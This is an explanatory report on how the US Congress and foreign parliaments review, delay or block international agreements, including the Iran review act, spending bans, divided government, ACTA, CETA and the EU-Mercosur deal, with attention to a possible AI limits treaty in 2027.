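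The Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval of the U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal on 15 October. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026) presented it as a chance for the Senate to debate the deal before it takes effect. On 1 December the two senators expected a vote within days, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026). The Senate's schedule now allows Merkley to call up the resolution from 8 December.

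The resolution against the Saudi nuclear deal needs only a simple majority in the Senate, unlike the Iran resolution of 2015. Trump could therefore lose the Senate vote, but the deal would still stand. The House does not expect to vote before the deadline, according to Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he’ll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), and Trump could veto a resolution that passed both houses. The sponsors have said they want to put legislators' views on record. Democrats will control both houses in January, after the review ends.

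American arms sales follow a similar pattern. In 2019 both houses passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. The proposed AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a comparable review of advanced AI chip exports.

### When the executive decides that a law does not apply

The Iran review act has no expiry date, so it was still in force when Trump signed the Islamabad memorandum with Iran in June 2026. In the memorandum, Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme unchanged during negotiations. The United States promised to waive sanctions on Iranian oil immediately, although the act forbids relief during the review.

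The White House sent Congress the three-page text on 18 June. Within four days the Treasury had issued a licence allowing sales of Iranian oil. In *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, law professors who used to work at the State Department, wrote that they had found no sign of the side agreements American officials had mentioned, the Secretary of State's report on verification or the President's certification.

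The administration relied on a Justice Department opinion that it did not publish. Semafor reported that Vice President JD Vance was "quite confident" that the government could lift the sanctions temporarily without going to Congress. Others have tried to work out what the legal argument might be. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, went through the possibilities in Executive Functions' *The President is Legally Barred from Waiving Iranian Sanctions*:

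- **The memorandum is only a plan for talks.** The Republican senator Josh Hawley called it a template for further negotiations, as Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress* (2026) reported. Goldsmith replied that Iran had also made promises that applied at once. The Congressional Research Service, writing before the text was public, thought that a bare promise to negotiate might fall outside the Act.
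- **The Act covers only the deal of 2015.** Goldsmith considered this perhaps the administration's best argument, because parts of the Act mention the earlier negotiations. But the main duties apply to any President and any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.
- **The freeze starts only if the President submits the agreement.** The research service's report supports this reading, since it says that the President could waive sanctions if the administration decided that it had no duty to submit. Goldsmith thought that the freeze covered the period allowed for submission, whether or not the President used it.
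- **The Act interferes with the President's power over diplomacy.** Goldsmith knew of no Supreme Court decision that lets a President use a power granted by Congress while ignoring the conditions attached to it.

The administration could also argue that the licence gave little or no relief from the "statutory sanctions" that the Act protects. The Treasury issued it under emergency powers, and the State Department apparently did not waive several oil sanctions that Congress had imposed by statute, according to Just Security's *Expert Q&A*. Kittrie, in International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, still considered the licence an apparent violation.

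Another article in Just Security argued that Congress should repeal the Act, because a wait of about 35 days would block the relief the diplomacy depended on. This is a real drawback of report-and-wait laws, since negotiators who must wait cannot promise an immediate exchange, and the other side may hold back its own concessions until the period ends.

Nobody forced the administration to comply. Senior House Democrats Meeks, Smith and Himes wrote to ask when it would follow the law. The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* reported that the Republican senator Lindsey Graham had expected a review and a vote. But a disapproval would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and then enough votes to override a veto. Goldsmith doubted that members of Congress could sue, since the Act does not authorise them to. He also thought that a competing business would struggle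 to prove that the waivers had caused its losses.

The memorandum soon collapsed. Iran attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, American aircraft bombed Iran in response, and on 7 July the Treasury revoked the licence and gave companies until 17 July to end their transactions. The 30-day waiting period after submission ran to 18 July, so if the administration had observed it, the licence would never have taken effect.

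### Limits on "armaments"

Congress has chosen the stricter default for arms control. Unless it acts, the armaments provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the US Code, bars the executive from committing the United States to a militarily significant limit. President Nixon met the requirement without a treaty in 1972, when Congress approved by joint resolution a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union on missile numbers.

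Several of the provision's terms may let a President avoid it. "Obligate" seems to exclude non-binding commitments. In 1991, for example, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and the Soviet Union responded with cuts of its own. The cuts were militarily significant, but neither country had a legal duty to make them. The provision also covers action "pursuant to" this Act or any other, so a President might claim that it doesn't apply to an agreement based only on constitutional powers, though Congress would certainly dispute that.

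"Armaments" is the hardest term to apply to new technology, because the Act does not define it. Missiles and warheads clearly count. An agreement never to let AI launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision would restrict how the armed forces use their weapons, and a lawyer could plausibly call that a limit on armaments. A cap on the computing power that any company may use to train an AI model would not mention weapons, but it would limit what the armed forces could buy, and opponents would argue that the provision therefore covers it. Supporters could reply that in section 123 Congress treated civil reactors separately from weapons, even though reactors can help a country build them.

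The breadth of the agreement would probably matter more than the technology's military potential. Almost any advanced technology has military uses, so if potential alone were enough, the President could make almost no binding promises about computer chips or satellites without Congress. The case for applying the provision would be stronger if the agreement named military systems, or if the Defense Department concluded that it would lose an important capability.

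### Withholding money

Congress can also forbid the executive to spend money on an agreement. In October 1998 it barred the Environmental Protection Agency from using its funds to issue rules "for the purpose of implementation, or in preparation for implementation" of the Kyoto Protocol. Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican, had promoted the ban, which applied because the Senate had not approved the protocol. Congress repeated the ban over the next two years.

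The ban did not prevent the United States from signing the protocol three weeks later, since signing required no new rules. It was also open to dispute which rules the ban covered. The agency could say that it was regulating pollution under existing law, while opponents called the same work a backdoor attempt to carry out Kyoto. Spending bans of this kind usually expire with the annual funding law that contains them, so their supporters have to get them passed again each year.

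A ban can also cover the talks themselves. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to cooperate bilaterally with China unless a law specifically authorised it. The Justice Department concluded that Congress could not use the ban to stop the President's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy, and the White House office took part in talks with Chinese officials that May. GAO, the congressional audit agency, found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. Nobody was punished, but Congress has kept renewing a version of the ban, now with an exception for activities that pose no security risk.

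Congress has also tried to enforce reporting by denying funds for unreported agreements, in the financial years 1988 and 1989 and again from 2005 to 2007. The Cato Institute points out that these bans ended as soon as the executive sent in the agreement, so the executive lost little by reporting late. The institute proposes an automatic ban on spending for any agreement reported late, which would last until a majority in both houses voted to lift it.

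### What Congress gets to see

Congress cannot review an agreement it does not know about, so the Case-Zablocki Act requires the executive to report international agreements to it. Since the Act was changed in 2022, this duty has also covered any non-binding instrument that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for in writing.

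The right to request texts gives the minority party some power. The administration had announced the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, but had not released the text. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee requested it, and the Secretary of State supplied the diplomatic notes, according to the Congressional Research Service.

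The Act still has large gaps. It exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authorities. The Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway. The State Department reported a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI, but Congress might never receive a similar one that the Defense Department negotiated itself. The Act also requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but has no explicit rule for non-binding oral commitments.

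Reporting can also become a formality. According to the Cato Institute's account of GAO's 2026 review, the State Department missed the 120-day deadline for publishing agreement texts about half the time and spread the information over four web pages. Congress also learns little about the department's legal reasoning from its standard reference to the President's constitutional powers.

Outsiders may be able to enforce the duty to publish. The publisher of Lawfare, a website on national security law, sued the State Department over late and missing texts. On 31 August 2026 a federal court let most of the case proceed, because the plaintiff had plausibly claimed to lack information that the law entitled it to see. Outsiders have no similar basis to sue under the Iran review act. If the ruling stands, Congress could make other agreement laws easier to enforce by adding a duty to publish, though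 a court order would force only disclosure.

### Bills that would require a Senate vote

Some legislators want to stop the President from choosing the legal form of agreements on particular subjects. Congress has done this before. Since 1999, for example, a statute has barred the United States from joining the International Criminal Court except by treaty.

The No Climate Treaties Act of 2026 would apply the same approach to climate agreements, preventing another President from rejoining the Paris Agreement on executive authority. The bill has only Republican co-sponsors and would need Democratic votes to end debate in the Senate. It will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

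A bill on pandemic agreements got further. After Covid-19, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating an agreement on preparing for pandemics, and Republicans feared that Biden would join it without the Senate's approval. In 2023 Ron Johnson, who had tried to turn the Iran deal into a treaty, introduced a bill to treat any such pandemic agreement as a treaty. The House passed a version in September 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate, then under Democratic control, did not vote on it. WHO members adopted the agreement in May 2025, after Trump had ordered the United States to leave the organisation.

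Both bills face a problem of timing. A President who wants an agreement will veto a law that sends it to a hostile Senate, and the law is less urgent under a President who would sign it, because that President does not intend to join the agreement. Congress has had more success adding its terms to the annual defence bill, which Presidents are reluctant to veto. It passed the 2022 changes to the Case-Zablocki Act and the 2023 limit on leaving NATO this way.

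## What divided government changes

A government is divided when the President's party does not control both houses of Congress. Many people expect international agreements to fail at such times, because the opposition decides what comes to a vote and gains politically when the President loses. The nuclear test ban fits this pattern, since a Republican Senate rejected a treaty that a Democratic President had signed. So does the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which President Obama never sent to Congress, which Republicans controlled.

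Other agreements fit badly with the claim that divided government makes ratification harder. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, when the party opposing the President controlled both houses of Congress. The Biodiversity Convention stalled in 1994, when Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses. The Law of the Sea convention got no Senate vote in 2004, when Republicans controlled all three. A few famous cases can't settle the question, so political scientists have tested the claim on larger samples.

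### Trade policy under a hostile Congress

The best-known evidence for the claim is *Divided government and U.S. trade policy* (Lohmann and O'Halloran, 1994), which covers 1949 to 1990. Lohmann and O'Halloran reason that Presidents favour freer trade and use any authority Congress gives them to lower barriers, but get more support from their own party than from the other. They reported that Congress tightened its limits on the President's trade authority when government was divided and loosened them when it was unified, and that American trade policy was significantly more protectionist under divided government.

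The study period makes the second result hard to interpret. Government was divided for 24 of the 42 years, and in each of those 24 a Republican President faced a Democratic majority in at least one house. The sample therefore can't show what happens when a Democratic President faces a Republican Congress.

In *Divided Government and U.S. Trade Policy*, Karol (2000) argued that divided government has no consistent effect on trade policy because the result depends on which party holds the presidency and which controls Congress. Congressional Democrats were relatively supportive of free trade before 1970, whoever was President, and congressional Republicans have been since then. An opposition majority that supports free trade more than the President's own party does should therefore make trade agreements easier to pass.

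Votes since 1990 support Karol's argument. When the House approved NAFTA in 1993, Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but most of the votes in favour came from Republicans. In 2015 a Republican Congress renewed fast track for President Obama over the opposition of most Democrats. Congress also passed the fast-track laws of 1974, 1988 and 2002 under divided government.

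Lohmann and O'Halloran's first result, about the conditions Congress attaches, holds up better. In 1934, with one party in control, Congress let the President cut tariffs without a further vote. In 1974, a Democratic Congress dealing with a Republican President passed a law that made the President consult Congress and return for approval. So a divided government may still make trade agreements, but with tighter conditions from Congress.

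*Labor Standards in U.S. Trade Politics*, an article in the Journal of World Trade, argues that liberal trade policy since the early 1990s has depended instead on whether the two parties could agree about labour standards. Such policy was possible under divided government when they agreed, and difficult even under unified government when they did not. The USMCA fits this account because it passed easily once House Democrats had won changes on labour.

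### How long treaties wait

The evidence on treaties supports the common claim even less. Krutz and Peake (2009), in *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements*, found that treaties took longer to ratify when the President's party held more seats in Congress. They found this puzzling and left it largely unexplained. They also treated the process as a single delay, combining the time the President took to send a treaty to the Senate with the time the Senate took to act on it.

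*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) separates the time presidents take to send a treaty to the Senate from the time the Senate takes to act on it. The paper covers 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed since 1945 and that needed the Senate's consent. Presidents had sent 320 of them to the Senate, after 1.8 years on average, and the Senate took another two years on average. About a quarter of the 352 never completed the process. The paper then uses survival models on the years 1967 to 2008 to estimate how much each factor lengthened or shortened these waits.

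| Factor | Wait affected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| President's party holds one standard deviation more seats in Congress | To reach the Senate | Nearly 25 per cent longer |
| Senate committee chair is one standard deviation more conservative | In the Senate | Nearly 40 per cent longer |
| Treaty needs an implementing law | In the Senate | About 40 per cent longer |
| No presidential election that year | In the Senate | About 40 per cent slower |

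A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average. Kelley and Pevehouse also converted these effects into years. They calculated, for example, that an implementing law adds six years to the median wait for a human rights treaty. Those treaties are by far the slowest kind, so the percentages are a better guide.

A separate indicator for divided government had no statistically significant effect. The share of seats held by the President's party mattered, but in the opposite direction from the common claim. In a typical year, Presidents sent the Senate 16 per cent of the treaties they had not yet submitted if their party had a majority, and 20 per cent if it did not. That difference is small and just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

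Kelley and Pevehouse explain this by opportunity cost, the value of what the President and the Senate could otherwise do with the same time. A President with a friendly Congress can pass domestic laws that voters notice, so treaties get lower priority. A State Department official told them that "treaties don't have a constituency". Once a treaty had reached the Senate, the share of seats held by the President's party made no clear difference by itself. But the delay caused by an implementing law grew as that share rose. This fits their explanation, because such a law competes directly with the rest of the party's programme.

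Most of these treaties were obscure, whereas an agreement to limit advanced AI would be prominent and contested. The theory also allows for exceptions when a President values a treaty highly. AI also has something closer to a constituency. In one exit poll after the 2026 midterm elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The results on implementing laws and committee chairs probably apply to an AI agreement better than the result on seats does.

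Elections also affect contested treaties differently from routine ones. On average, the Senate approved 8.5 multilateral treaties in presidential election years, 5.5 in midterm years and 4.2 in other years, with a rush in the autumn before a presidential election. Campaigns slow domestic legislation, which leaves time for routine treaties. A treaty that divides the parties has a better chance after the election. President Obama put off the vote on New START until after the 2010 midterms, which gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support it, according to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019). A Lawfare commentary criticized Obama for waiting until the 2012 election year to push for the Law of the Sea treaty.

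### Control of the agenda and the 67th vote

The common claim mixes up party control, the President's distance from the pivotal senator, and polarisation, the gap between the two parties.

Party control of the Senate determines who chairs its committees and who schedules votes. A hostile chair can hold a treaty for years, as Jesse Helms did. Leaders from the President's own party can also leave a treaty off the schedule, as they did in 1994 and 2004. Government is usually called divided even when the opposition holds only the House, which has no vote on treaties. In December 2012 Republicans held only the House, and the UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed in the Democratic-held Senate by 61 votes to 38.

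The final vote depends more on the pivotal senator than on which party controls the Senate. No President's party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so even a President whose party controls Congress needs votes from the other party. If a President's party grows from 49 senators to 51, it gains control of the Senate and every committee chair, but the number of opposition votes the President needs falls only from 18 to 16.

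Whether the opposition will supply those votes depends on polarisation. Kreps and colleagues list the share of each party's senators who voted for 15 major arms control agreements, bilateral or wider, that Washington and Moscow have both joined since 1945. Every agreement signed by a Republican President won the support of at least 88 per cent of each party's senators. These include Nixon's treaty on missile defences, which a Senate with 55 Democrats approved by 88 votes to 2, and Reagan's on medium-range missiles, which a Democratic Senate approved by 93 to 5.

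Treaties signed by Democratic presidents also did well at first. At least 76 per cent of Republican senators voted for them in the 1960s and 1970, but only 7 per cent voted for the test ban in 1999 and 32 per cent for New START. The Senate never voted on SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that President Carter signed in 1979, although Democrats controlled both houses.

Carter first faced trouble within his own party. Several Democratic senators were hawks, and the administration needed Sam Nunn of Georgia to vouch for the SALT II treaty. Nunn wanted defence spending to rise by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Carter, who had asked for 3 per cent, resisted for months before announcing an increase of about 4 per cent on 12 December 1979. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the administration gave up on the treaty.

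A more hostile Senate can thus make a treaty more expensive without defeating it. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he submitted New START in May 2010. After Republicans gained seats in the midterms, he added $4.1 billion but still did not keep the support of Jon Kyl, the Arizona Republican he had tried to win over in at least 30 exchanges. In Kreps and colleagues' model, polarisation increases these payments, reduces the arms cuts a treaty can make and gives Presidents more reason to avoid the Senate.

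### Is polarisation the reason treaties have dried up?

Obama's use of treaties is the most often cited example of polarisation affecting treaty making. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) used regressions to compare Obama's first three years with earlier Presidents' records on how often they used treaties and how long the Senate delayed them. Obama made executive agreements at about the usual rate but used far fewer treaties, even with a Democratic Senate. The paper attributes this partly to polarisation, particularly conservatives' readiness to oppose significant treaties.

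*An Empirical Look at US Treaty Practice*, an article in AJIL Unbound, offers a rival explanation, connecting the rise and fall in treaties with world events. The end of the Cold War opened an unusual period of cooperation, so any later decade would look low compared with the 1990s. Kelley and Pevehouse's counts give this some support. The United States signed at least four multilateral treaties every year until 2003. After that it signed only one in each of three years, and in 2008, under President George W. Bush, it signed none. Signings were therefore falling before Obama took office. Expected opposition in the Senate may also have discouraged some signatures, and treaty counts cannot separate the two causes.

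Jeffrey Peake returned to the question in *Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (2023), which measures how many treaties each Senate received, how long the Foreign Relations Committee took over them and which ones stalled. Pop-Lazić's review of the book, *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy* (2023), reports that multilateral treaties were the least likely to win approval. Peake also examined 3,045 published executive agreements, from Bush's second term to Trump's first, and found that presidents had recently relied more often on their own authority.

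Other recent work suggests that polarisation varies by subject. Friedrichs and Tama (2022), in *Polarization and US foreign policy*, review a set of new studies. In one, Florian Böller finds that Presidents have become less able to win Senate approval as elected Republicans have become more conservative. Others find that Democrats and Republicans still vote together on foreign policy surprisingly often, and that the anti-establishment wings of both parties sometimes combine against their leaders to limit the President's use of force. Rachel Myrick finds that American polarisation also weakens foreign confidence in the United States and makes citizens of other countries less willing to cooperate with it.

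Congress does not yet split neatly along party lines on AI. In November 2026, two House Democrats and a Republican launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which more than two dozen members have joined. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties were also pressing for tighter controls on chip exports. If the parties harden their positions before there is a treaty to vote on, the votes discussed below will be harder to win.

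### The numbers for 2027

From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44. Democrats have won at least 259 of the 435 House seats. If all senators vote and every Democrat supports a treaty, it needs the votes of 11 Republicans, a quarter of them. The table compares that requirement with four earlier treaties, all submitted by Democratic Presidents.

| Treaty | Senators in the Democratic caucus | Republicans needed if all 100 vote | Republicans who voted yes |
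|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1999 | 45 | 22 | 4 |
| New START, 2010 | 58 | 9 | 13 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 53 | 14 | 8 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 50 | 17 | 21 |
| A treaty in 2027 | 56 | 11 | – |

Eleven is a modest target by these standards, and two of the four treaties beat it. Other routes need different numbers:

- An agreement approved by statute needs four Republicans to end debate in the Senate, assuming that all Democrats support it and no law limits the debate.
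- A condition attached to a treaty needs no Republicans, so Democrats could add their own terms to anything the President submitted, although he could then refuse to ratify it.
- A law passed over a veto needs 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

In the Senate, then, overriding the President takes exactly as many votes as approving a treaty.

The table leaves out an advantage of divided government. In 2027 a Republican President will face a Democratic Senate, as Nixon and Reagan did when their treaties were approved. If President Trump signed limits on AI, Republican senators would have little reason to suspect that he wanted them for their own sake, a suspicion that made it harder for Carter and Obama to win votes for their treaties. Democrats who wanted stricter limits would probably accept mild ones rather than none. A treaty that Trump supported could well win approval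 more easily than the same treaty from a Democratic President whose party held both houses.

Caution is warranted because Republican Presidents chose which arms treaties to sign, most of the large majorities date from before 1997, and some Democrats might prefer to deny Trump a success. But the likeliest obstacle in this case is that the President will not negotiate, so the claim that divided government blocks agreements is nearly backwards here.

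### When Congress is keener than the President

The incoming majority seems more eager than the President to limit AI. Its members have proposed measures ranging from mandatory shutdown systems to a ban on superintelligence, while the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. Putnam's theory can describe this situation, although most of the literature assumes a willing executive and a reluctant legislature. If the President's ideal point is 1 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale of strictness and the median legislator's is 4, Congress would pass any deal up to 8, but the President would accept nothing above 2. A foreign government that insists on at least 3 would therefore get no deal.

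Congress can't make the President negotiate by ordering talks, since the executive treats such orders as non-binding. Its majority can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and pass a concurrent resolution calling for negotiations, none of which needs the President's signature. These steps put pressure on the administration and show foreign governments that a deal could pass, but Congress can't sign an agreement with them itself.

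The new majority also has no single plan. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December 2026 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not said where he stands. In the House, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions.

Spending bans are an obvious tool for a Congress that can't pass much else, and Friedrichs and Tama cite evidence that legislators have used them more as polarisation has grown. They work far better for stopping an executive from acting than for making it act. Congress could refuse to fund something the President wanted to do with AI, but it could not use a spending ban to make him bargain in good faith with China.

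Congress could do more to encourage an international agreement by passing domestic law. If it limited AI development at home, American companies would have a reason to want the same rules for foreign rivals, as CFC producers did in the 1980s, and the President might come to prefer an agreement to limits that apply only to the United States. A law that only authorizes an official to act would have less effect. One bipartisan House bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model, but an unwilling Secretary could leave the power unused. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain because the parties will share power.

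Congress has previously imposed its terms on a reluctant President by attaching them to a bill he wanted. In September 1992 a Democratic Congress put a nine-month halt to nuclear testing into a spending bill for energy and water projects. President George H. W. Bush opposed the halt but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in Texas. In the terms of the worked example, the accelerator was a side payment, but from Congress to the President. The law also called for a plan to reach a worldwide test ban by the end of September 1996. President Clinton negotiated the treaty and signed it just before that deadline, but by then Republicans controlled the Senate, which later rejected it.

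A similar bargain on AI would most likely be made through the annual defence bill, to which legislators were already trying to add chip controls in late 2026. A majority that cannot get this President to negotiate could also use such a bill to set the terms of an AI agreement in advance and promise a quick vote on any text that met them. Trump would have less reason to veto that than an order to negotiate, because he would not have to use it. The authority could still be available to whoever takes office in January 2029.

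## Parliaments outside the United States

In most other democracies the government holds office only while a majority in parliament supports it, so it can usually win approval for the agreements it signs. Legislatures outside the United States have still stopped or delayed several large agreements. One covered intellectual property and the internet, and the Obama administration had planned to join it without a vote in Congress.

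### Who has to approve

| Legislature | What it can do | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | Approve a treaty, attach conditions or take no vote | Two-thirds of senators present |
| European Parliament | Accept or reject, without amendments | Majority of votes cast |
| Parliaments of EU countries, for some agreements | Accept or reject | Usually a majority, but in every country |
| British House of Commons | Object, which delays ratification | None to approve; a majority to object |
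| Taiwan's legislature | Review and vote on agreements with China | Majority |
| Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress | Decide on ratification of important treaties | Majority of all members |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates agreements for the EU. The Council, where ministers from the 27 governments meet, authorises their signature and concludes them. On trade it normally decides by a qualified majority, meaning 55 per cent of the countries with 65 per cent of the population. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, the European Parliament must also consent to almost every trade agreement. A "mixed" agreement includes subjects that EU countries still control, so each country has to ratify it too. In Belgium, ratification involves regional parliaments.

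Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to put most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days. If neither House objects, the government can ratify. If the Commons objects, a minister can explain why the treaty should still be ratified, which starts another 21 days, and the Commons can keep objecting indefinitely. If only the Lords objects, the government can ratify after explaining why. In January 2024 the Lords voted by 214 to 171 that the government should not yet ratify an asylum treaty with Rwanda, but the government ratified it that April.

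The British rule resembles an American report-and-wait law, since a treaty goes ahead if Parliament does nothing. But the Act doesn't guarantee a debate, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. MPs have more influence when a treaty requires a change in British law, because the government then has to pass a bill.

### ACTA: a technology agreement stopped after protests

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) set common standards for enforcing intellectual property rights against both fake goods and illegal downloads. The EU, the United States and nine other countries negotiated it between 2007 and 2010. Business groups supported it, but opponents feared that it would make internet companies watch their customers and would obstruct trade in generic medicines.

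Members of the European Parliament first objected to the secrecy of the negotiations over the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). Leaked American documents had shown in 2008 that negotiators were briefing industry lobbies but not public-interest groups, according to Crespy and Parks in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*. In March 2010 a large majority of Parliament demanded access to the texts. But when Parliament voted on the substance of the agreement that November, a majority supported it.

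In early 2012, soon after 22 EU governments had signed the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), protests spread through central and eastern Europe. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people marched in Warsaw. Poland's prime minister said the country would not ratify the agreement, and six other governments halted ratification. Digital rights groups had not organised the first protests, but they used them to lobby undecided members of the European Parliament. The member in charge of the file resigned, complaining that the right wanted to rush the vote before the public noticed.

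The European Commission referred the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) to the EU's Court of Justice and asked the European Parliament to wait for the ruling. Parliament refused and on 4 July 2012 rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions, according to its *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)* (2012). Many of those who abstained had wanted to wait. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ever ratified it.

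Crespy and Parks argue that ACTA's opponents won because protesters outside Parliament and allies inside it worked together. Their 18 interviews were mostly with opponents, and they chose a case in which opposition had succeeded. Dür and Mateo, in *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, interviewed 80 groups on both sides and similarly concluded that citizen groups with little money drew the public in, while business lobbies were poorly prepared for a public argument. The timing supports both accounts, since the Parliament elected in 2009 backed ACTA in 2010 and later rejected it, so no election explains the change.

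Parliament's rejection of ACTA also drew on an earlier success. In February 2010 it had refused an agreement that gave the United States access to European bank-transfer data, and it won concessions before accepting a new version. Kreilinger (2012) argued before the ACTA vote that this had made the threat of a veto credible. Revising ACTA, though, would have required the agreement of ten other governments, and nobody produced a revised text.

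### Wallonia and the EU-Canada agreement

The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada was a mixed agreement, so in 2016 every EU government had to agree to sign it. Belgium's federal government supported it but needed authority from the regional and community governments. On 14 October the parliament of Wallonia, a French-speaking region of about 3.6 million people, voted against CETA by 46 to 16, with one abstention, as Eurasia Review's *Belgium* reported. Paul Magnette, the region's Socialist leader, refused to let Belgium sign. By 22 October every other EU country was ready to sign.

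Magnette's main objection concerned the tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. After two weeks of talks Wallonia obtained four things:

- a binding statement, agreed with Canada, on how to interpret the text;
- the exclusion of the investor tribunals from the parts of CETA that would apply before full ratification;
- a promise that Belgium would ask the Court of Justice whether the tribunals were compatible with EU law;
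- a declaration that the region could still refuse to ratify.

The Walloon parliament then approved signature by 58 votes to 5, and the EU and Canada signed on 30 October. CEPS, a Brussels research institute, judged that the interpretive statement added little to what the text already implied, beyond immediate work on a code of conduct for the tribunals' members. Keeping the tribunals out of operation was a more substantial gain. They still cannot start work until every country ratifies, although the rest of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017.

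Ten of the 27 EU countries, including France, Italy, Poland and Belgium, had still not ratified the EU-Canada trade deal by June 2026. Wallonia's government had by then adopted a draft decree to ratify it, but the regional parliament had yet to pass the decree (Kroet, 2026, *Belgium's Wallonia must ratify EU-Canada trade deal quickly, its leader urges*).

Outright rejection by a national parliament has had little effect. In July 2020 Cyprus's parliament voted 37 to 18 against CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement. Under a 2016 EU Council statement, provisional application must end if a country's ratification fails permanently, but only once that country's government formally notifies the others. Cyprus's government never gave notice, so provisional application continued.

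### Mercosur: a pause that did not stop the deal

The European Commission tried to avoid a repeat of CETA in its agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay. Negotiations began in 2000 and produced an outline deal in 2019. In 2020 the European Parliament declared that the agreement could not be ratified "as it stands", and it later asked for stronger commitments on climate and deforestation. Further talks added a commitment on deforestation but no trade sanctions to enforce it. In exchange, the South American countries gained a way to seek compensation if new EU rules reduced their exports.

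In September 2025 the Commission presented the result as two agreements. The full partnership needs unanimous approval from the Council and ratification by all 27 member states. The interim trade agreement covers only subjects under the EU's exclusive control, so no national parliament votes on it. It needs a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament's consent.

France, Austria, Poland, Hungary and Ireland voted against the deal in January 2026 and Belgium abstained, Euronews (2026) reported. The six countries have about 31 per cent of the EU's population, and they needed more than 35 per cent to block the deal. Italy could have stopped it by joining them.

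Opponents turned to Parliament, which voted on 21 January, four days after the signing, to ask the Court of Justice whether the two agreements were compatible with the EU treaties. The vote was 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Resolution seeking an opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) records, among other concerns, that splitting the deal might deprive national parliaments of their say. Parliament cannot vote on consent until the Court replies.

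The referral delayed Parliament's vote but not the agreement. The Council had already authorised provisional application, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced on 27 February that it would go ahead. Since 2009 the EU had normally waited for Parliament's consent before taking this step, though it did not wait for the post-Brexit trade agreement with Britain. In Verfassungsblog's *From Capacity to Necessity* (2026), Julian Schramm defends the decision as lawful, because a qualified majority of governments had approved it, and as necessary to the EU's credibility. Critics reply, with some justification, that it weakens democratic control. By the time members vote, companies will have traded under the agreement for at least a year, and refusal will be more disruptive than it would have been in January.

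The interim agreement has applied since 1 May 2026. Poland asked the Court to suspend it, but the Court's vice-president refused on 29 September because Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application*, 2026). Poland's main case continues. In early December the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that trade between the blocs had grown by 18 per cent from May to September (dpa-AFX, *Handel zwischen EU und Mercosur wächst*, 2026). He expects the Court's opinion in 2027, though MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) put the latest likely date at early 2028.

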